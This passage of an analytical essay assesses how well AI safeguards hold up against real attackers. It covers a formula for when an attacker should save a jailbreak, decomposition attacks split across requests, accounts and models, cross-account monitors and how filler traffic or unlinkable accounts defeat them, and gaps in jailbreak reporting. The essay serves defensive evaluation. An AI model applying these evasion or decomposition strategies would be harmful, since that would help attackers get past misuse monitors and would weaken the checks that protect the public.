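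Some test conditions make attacks look easier than they are. The Decoder points out that the company network GPT-5.5 broke into during the Institute's simulation had no active defenders, and that setting off alarms had no consequences. A jailbroken model would probably do worse against a company that defended its network and responded to alarms.

### Test attackers and real attackers

Professional red-teamers usually have more skill and better access than a novice, but there are few of them and their time is limited. Suppose 20 experts each spend 100 hours attacking a system, and 50,000 people each spend two hours attacking it after release. Even if an hour of the public's effort is only a tenth as productive as an expert's, the public does the equivalent of 10,000 expert hours, five times as much as the red team.

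The total hours that the public spends trying to jailbreak a model can overstate the threat. If a jailbreak takes 30 hours of learning from failed attempts, people who give up after two hours won't find it unless they build on each other's work. The number of people trying matters most for weaknesses that somebody could find by luck and for jailbreaks that people improve together online.

Real attackers may also be better organised than the novice in many threat models. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks. If the reports are accurate, developers can't assume that people with little scientific training are also bad at getting past safeguards.

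### Jailbreaks that attackers may be saving

Few visible attacks might mean that safeguards work, or that capable attackers are waiting. The July 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that an attacker with a strong jailbreak may do better to save it for a more capable model. The attacker could lose the jailbreak while waiting, if someone else reports it or the developer improves its safeguards.

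The essay's model gives the expected value of waiting Δ months as:

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Here h is the jailbreak's half-life, the time in which its chance of still working falls by half, and τ is the time in which models' capability doubles. The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak survives. The second is its value if it does, which grows by one unit with each doubling. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

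Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if this is negative

With the essay's doubling time of 4.3 months, the results are:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance that it still works | Expected value, if immediate use is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About a day | Almost 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

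Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if jailbreaks last long enough. With a half-life of six months, the gain is about 20%, which may be too little for an attacker who needs money now or fears arrest. The essay cites an estimate that the median software flaw kept secret by attackers lasts about five years, but nobody knows whether a jailbreak would last as long across several generations of models.

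The argument assumes that attackers plan ahead and that developers strengthen their safeguards after discovering an attack. The essay's author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence. The second assumption fails for some companies, whose new models are sometimes vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. An attacker who expects a jailbreak to keep working after it is used has little reason to save it.

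The formula also assumes that an attacker can use a jailbreak only once, but a careful attacker might use it quietly today and again on the next model. The assumed growth in a model's value as it becomes more capable is also a guess, since that value may level off or grow much faster.

Still, the argument weakens any inference from a lack of observed attacks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some capable group has a working jailbreak, and a 90% chance that such a group would use it and be noticed within a year. After a year with no observed attacks, the chance that such a group exists falls to 9%. If such groups often wait before using a jailbreak, so that the chance of noticing one within a year is only 30%, it falls only to 41%.

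A year with few known jailbreaks isn't evidence that attackers are stockpiling them, because strong safeguards or a lack of interested attackers would produce the same result. Red-team tests are more informative, since red-teamers are paid to reveal what they find. The possibility that attackers may be stockpiling jailbreaks is a good reason to repeat those tests whenever a much more capable model comes out, and to prepare for several saved jailbreaks appearing soon after its release.

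### Harm spread over many requests

Most safeguard tests score one request or one conversation at a time, but an attacker can split a harmful project into many requests that each look harmless, which researchers call a decomposition attack. For example, the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Refusing every such question would make a system useless, but a system that answers them all could still get a perfect score on a test that contains only openly harmful requests.

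In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a test for this problem from 4,800 generated questions. They kept 50 biology questions that weak open models usually got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and strong models without safety training agreed on. They define uplift as the share of harmful tasks completed with a strong model's help minus the share that a weak, unguarded model completes alone.

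GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, and at most 18.7% under the ordinary jailbreaks in the study. When the attacker spread each question over several requests, the share of right answers was 50.6%. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for part of that score. But the result is strong evidence that a low success rate for ordinary jailbreaks doesn't mean a model is protected against misuse spread over several requests.

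Defenders can respond by looking at a user's history. Brown and colleagues tested this using the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With one language model as the detector, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 when it also received the user's most suspicious earlier requests. Attackers who mixed in many harmless requests could still cause many false alarms.

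#### Monitoring across accounts

A user's history is incomplete if the user has several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups similar conversations from different accounts and has a language model review suspicious groups. They hid hacking projects among 100 times as many harmless conversations. The monitor caught 65.8% of the projects while wrongly blocking 1.47% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that saw only one conversation at a time caught 55% at the same rate of false blocks.

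This is a real but modest improvement. A project counted as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its harmful requests, so a caught attacker might already have obtained most of the help or might continue from another account. The advantage also shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a real service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. If a service had a million harmless conversations a day, a monitor that wrongly blocked 1.47% of them would block 14,700.

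Six red-teamers then attacked versions of the monitor for two months. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variations of the same attack in different sessions. A test that treats every session separately does not measure this benefit, so it can understate the protection of a service that monitors across accounts.

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identify a limit that better classifiers can't remove. Three unrelated customers might each ask an ordinary question, or one attacker might ask the same three questions from accounts that the service can't connect. If the service sees exactly the same thing in both cases, it has to make the same decisions, so it will either help the attacker or block the customers.

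Sun and colleagues tested ten defences on 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. A defence could wrongly block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. None stopped the attacks within those limits. The results look much worse than those of the cross-account monitor, partly because the harmless requests were much harder to tell from the attacks. They conclude that a service needs other evidence or barriers, such as reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts.

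A monitor's usefulness also depends on when it raises the alarm. An alarm raised after an agent has sent out stolen data may help investigators, but it doesn't prevent the theft. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 simulated records of AI agents at work. The monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.95 for harm spread over several requests. But all 17 did poorly on such attacks when they got credit only for raising their first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack.

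Pramod and colleagues allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless records, which would be far too many for a popular product if every alarm blocked a user. A detector with an AUC of 0.95 can therefore still give weak protection in practice.

#### Harm spread over several models

An attacker can also combine models from different developers. In the 2026 study of monitoring across accounts, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult hacking tasks on its own, but solved 37 to 40% when it could delegate parts of the work to GPT-5.2, which was never given a whole task. Testing either model by itself would not measure this combined ability, and neither developer would see everything the attacker was doing.

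### Switching to another model

If one model refuses an attacker, the attacker can try another. FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks for $58 each on Grok 4.5 but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the choice of model can matter much more than the attacker's skill. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the attacker's search for a vulnerable model as a race between finding one, giving up, and attracting the attention of security staff.

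Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success with the strongest model, 3% with a weaker one that is easy to jailbreak, and 1% without AI. A developer that makes the strongest model perfectly robust might claim to have lowered the chance from 5% to 1%. If every attacker switches to the weaker model, the chance falls only from 5% to 3%, which is half the claimed reduction. If 30% of attackers give up on AI and the rest switch, the average chance falls to 2.4%.

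Open weights make it harder to prevent people from switching models, because a developer can't ban someone who runs their own copy. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag for hacking at six to seven months in October. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

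These figures measure when a comparable model becomes available, but most people can't run the largest models themselves. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* (Tom's Hardware). Mozilla reported that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading closed model, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Attackers can rent computing power, but this costs money and may leave records.

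Developers can reply that safeguards still matter for tasks that only the strongest models can do. The 2025 benchmark by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues supports this, because its questions were too hard for the weak open models in the study, and an attacker gained by getting help from a guarded model. This is a good reply, but the benefit is mostly a delay. If open models trail closed ones by six months in hacking, strong safeguards on a new closed model keep its new abilities from many attackers for about six months, which defenders can use to fix flaws.

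The delay may also protect less than it seems to, since a model can be dangerous without being the best. Epoch AI reports that the open model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. The estimates of the delay cover general ability and hacking, so it could be longer or shorter for biological weapons.

### What reports of misuse can show

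Developers also learn from the misuse they catch. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty targets worldwide, disguising each task as innocent security work. Brown and colleagues write that Anthropic uncovered the operation by connecting evidence from separate sessions. The case shows that real attackers spread harm over many requests, and that investigators can sometimes discover it afterwards.

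Such reports can't establish how common misuse is, because they count only detected cases:

Detected cases = actual cases × share detected

If a company reports 10 cases of misuse one year and 20 the next, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have detected 40% of cases instead of 20%. Even if misuse is common, a company that doesn't detect it will have no cases to report.

A second, independent source of cases would help estimate the total. Suppose a developer finds 20 cases, police and victims find 10, and 5 are on both lists. The developer found half of the cases the others found, so it may have found about half of all cases, which would make the total about 40. This method underestimates the total if the most careful attackers avoid both kinds of detection, as they probably would.

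Reports from outside researchers have similar gaps. Rich Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, write in AI Frontiers that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A low number of reports may therefore mean that a company made reporting difficult.

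OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for chemical and biological jailbreaks require participants to sign confidentiality agreements, and the companies judge the severity of each report by criteria they don't publish. Some secrecy is sensible before a jailbreak is fixed, but indefinite secrecy prevents outsiders from learning how many serious jailbreaks people found or how long the fixes took. It may also discourage skilled people from taking part. Anthropic's programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open, though it doesn't pay. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement and publish the findings after coordinating the timing with the company.

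Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive jailbreak reports, grade them consistently and publish how often jailbreaks occur in each model, how severe they are and how quickly developers fix them. Gleave's organisation tests safeguards for developers, so he has a professional interest in outside scrutiny, but the proposal would produce direct evidence on premise 5. For example, repair times would let outsiders check Anthropic's expectation that public universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The statistics would still omit jailbreaks that their discoverers sell or keep secret.
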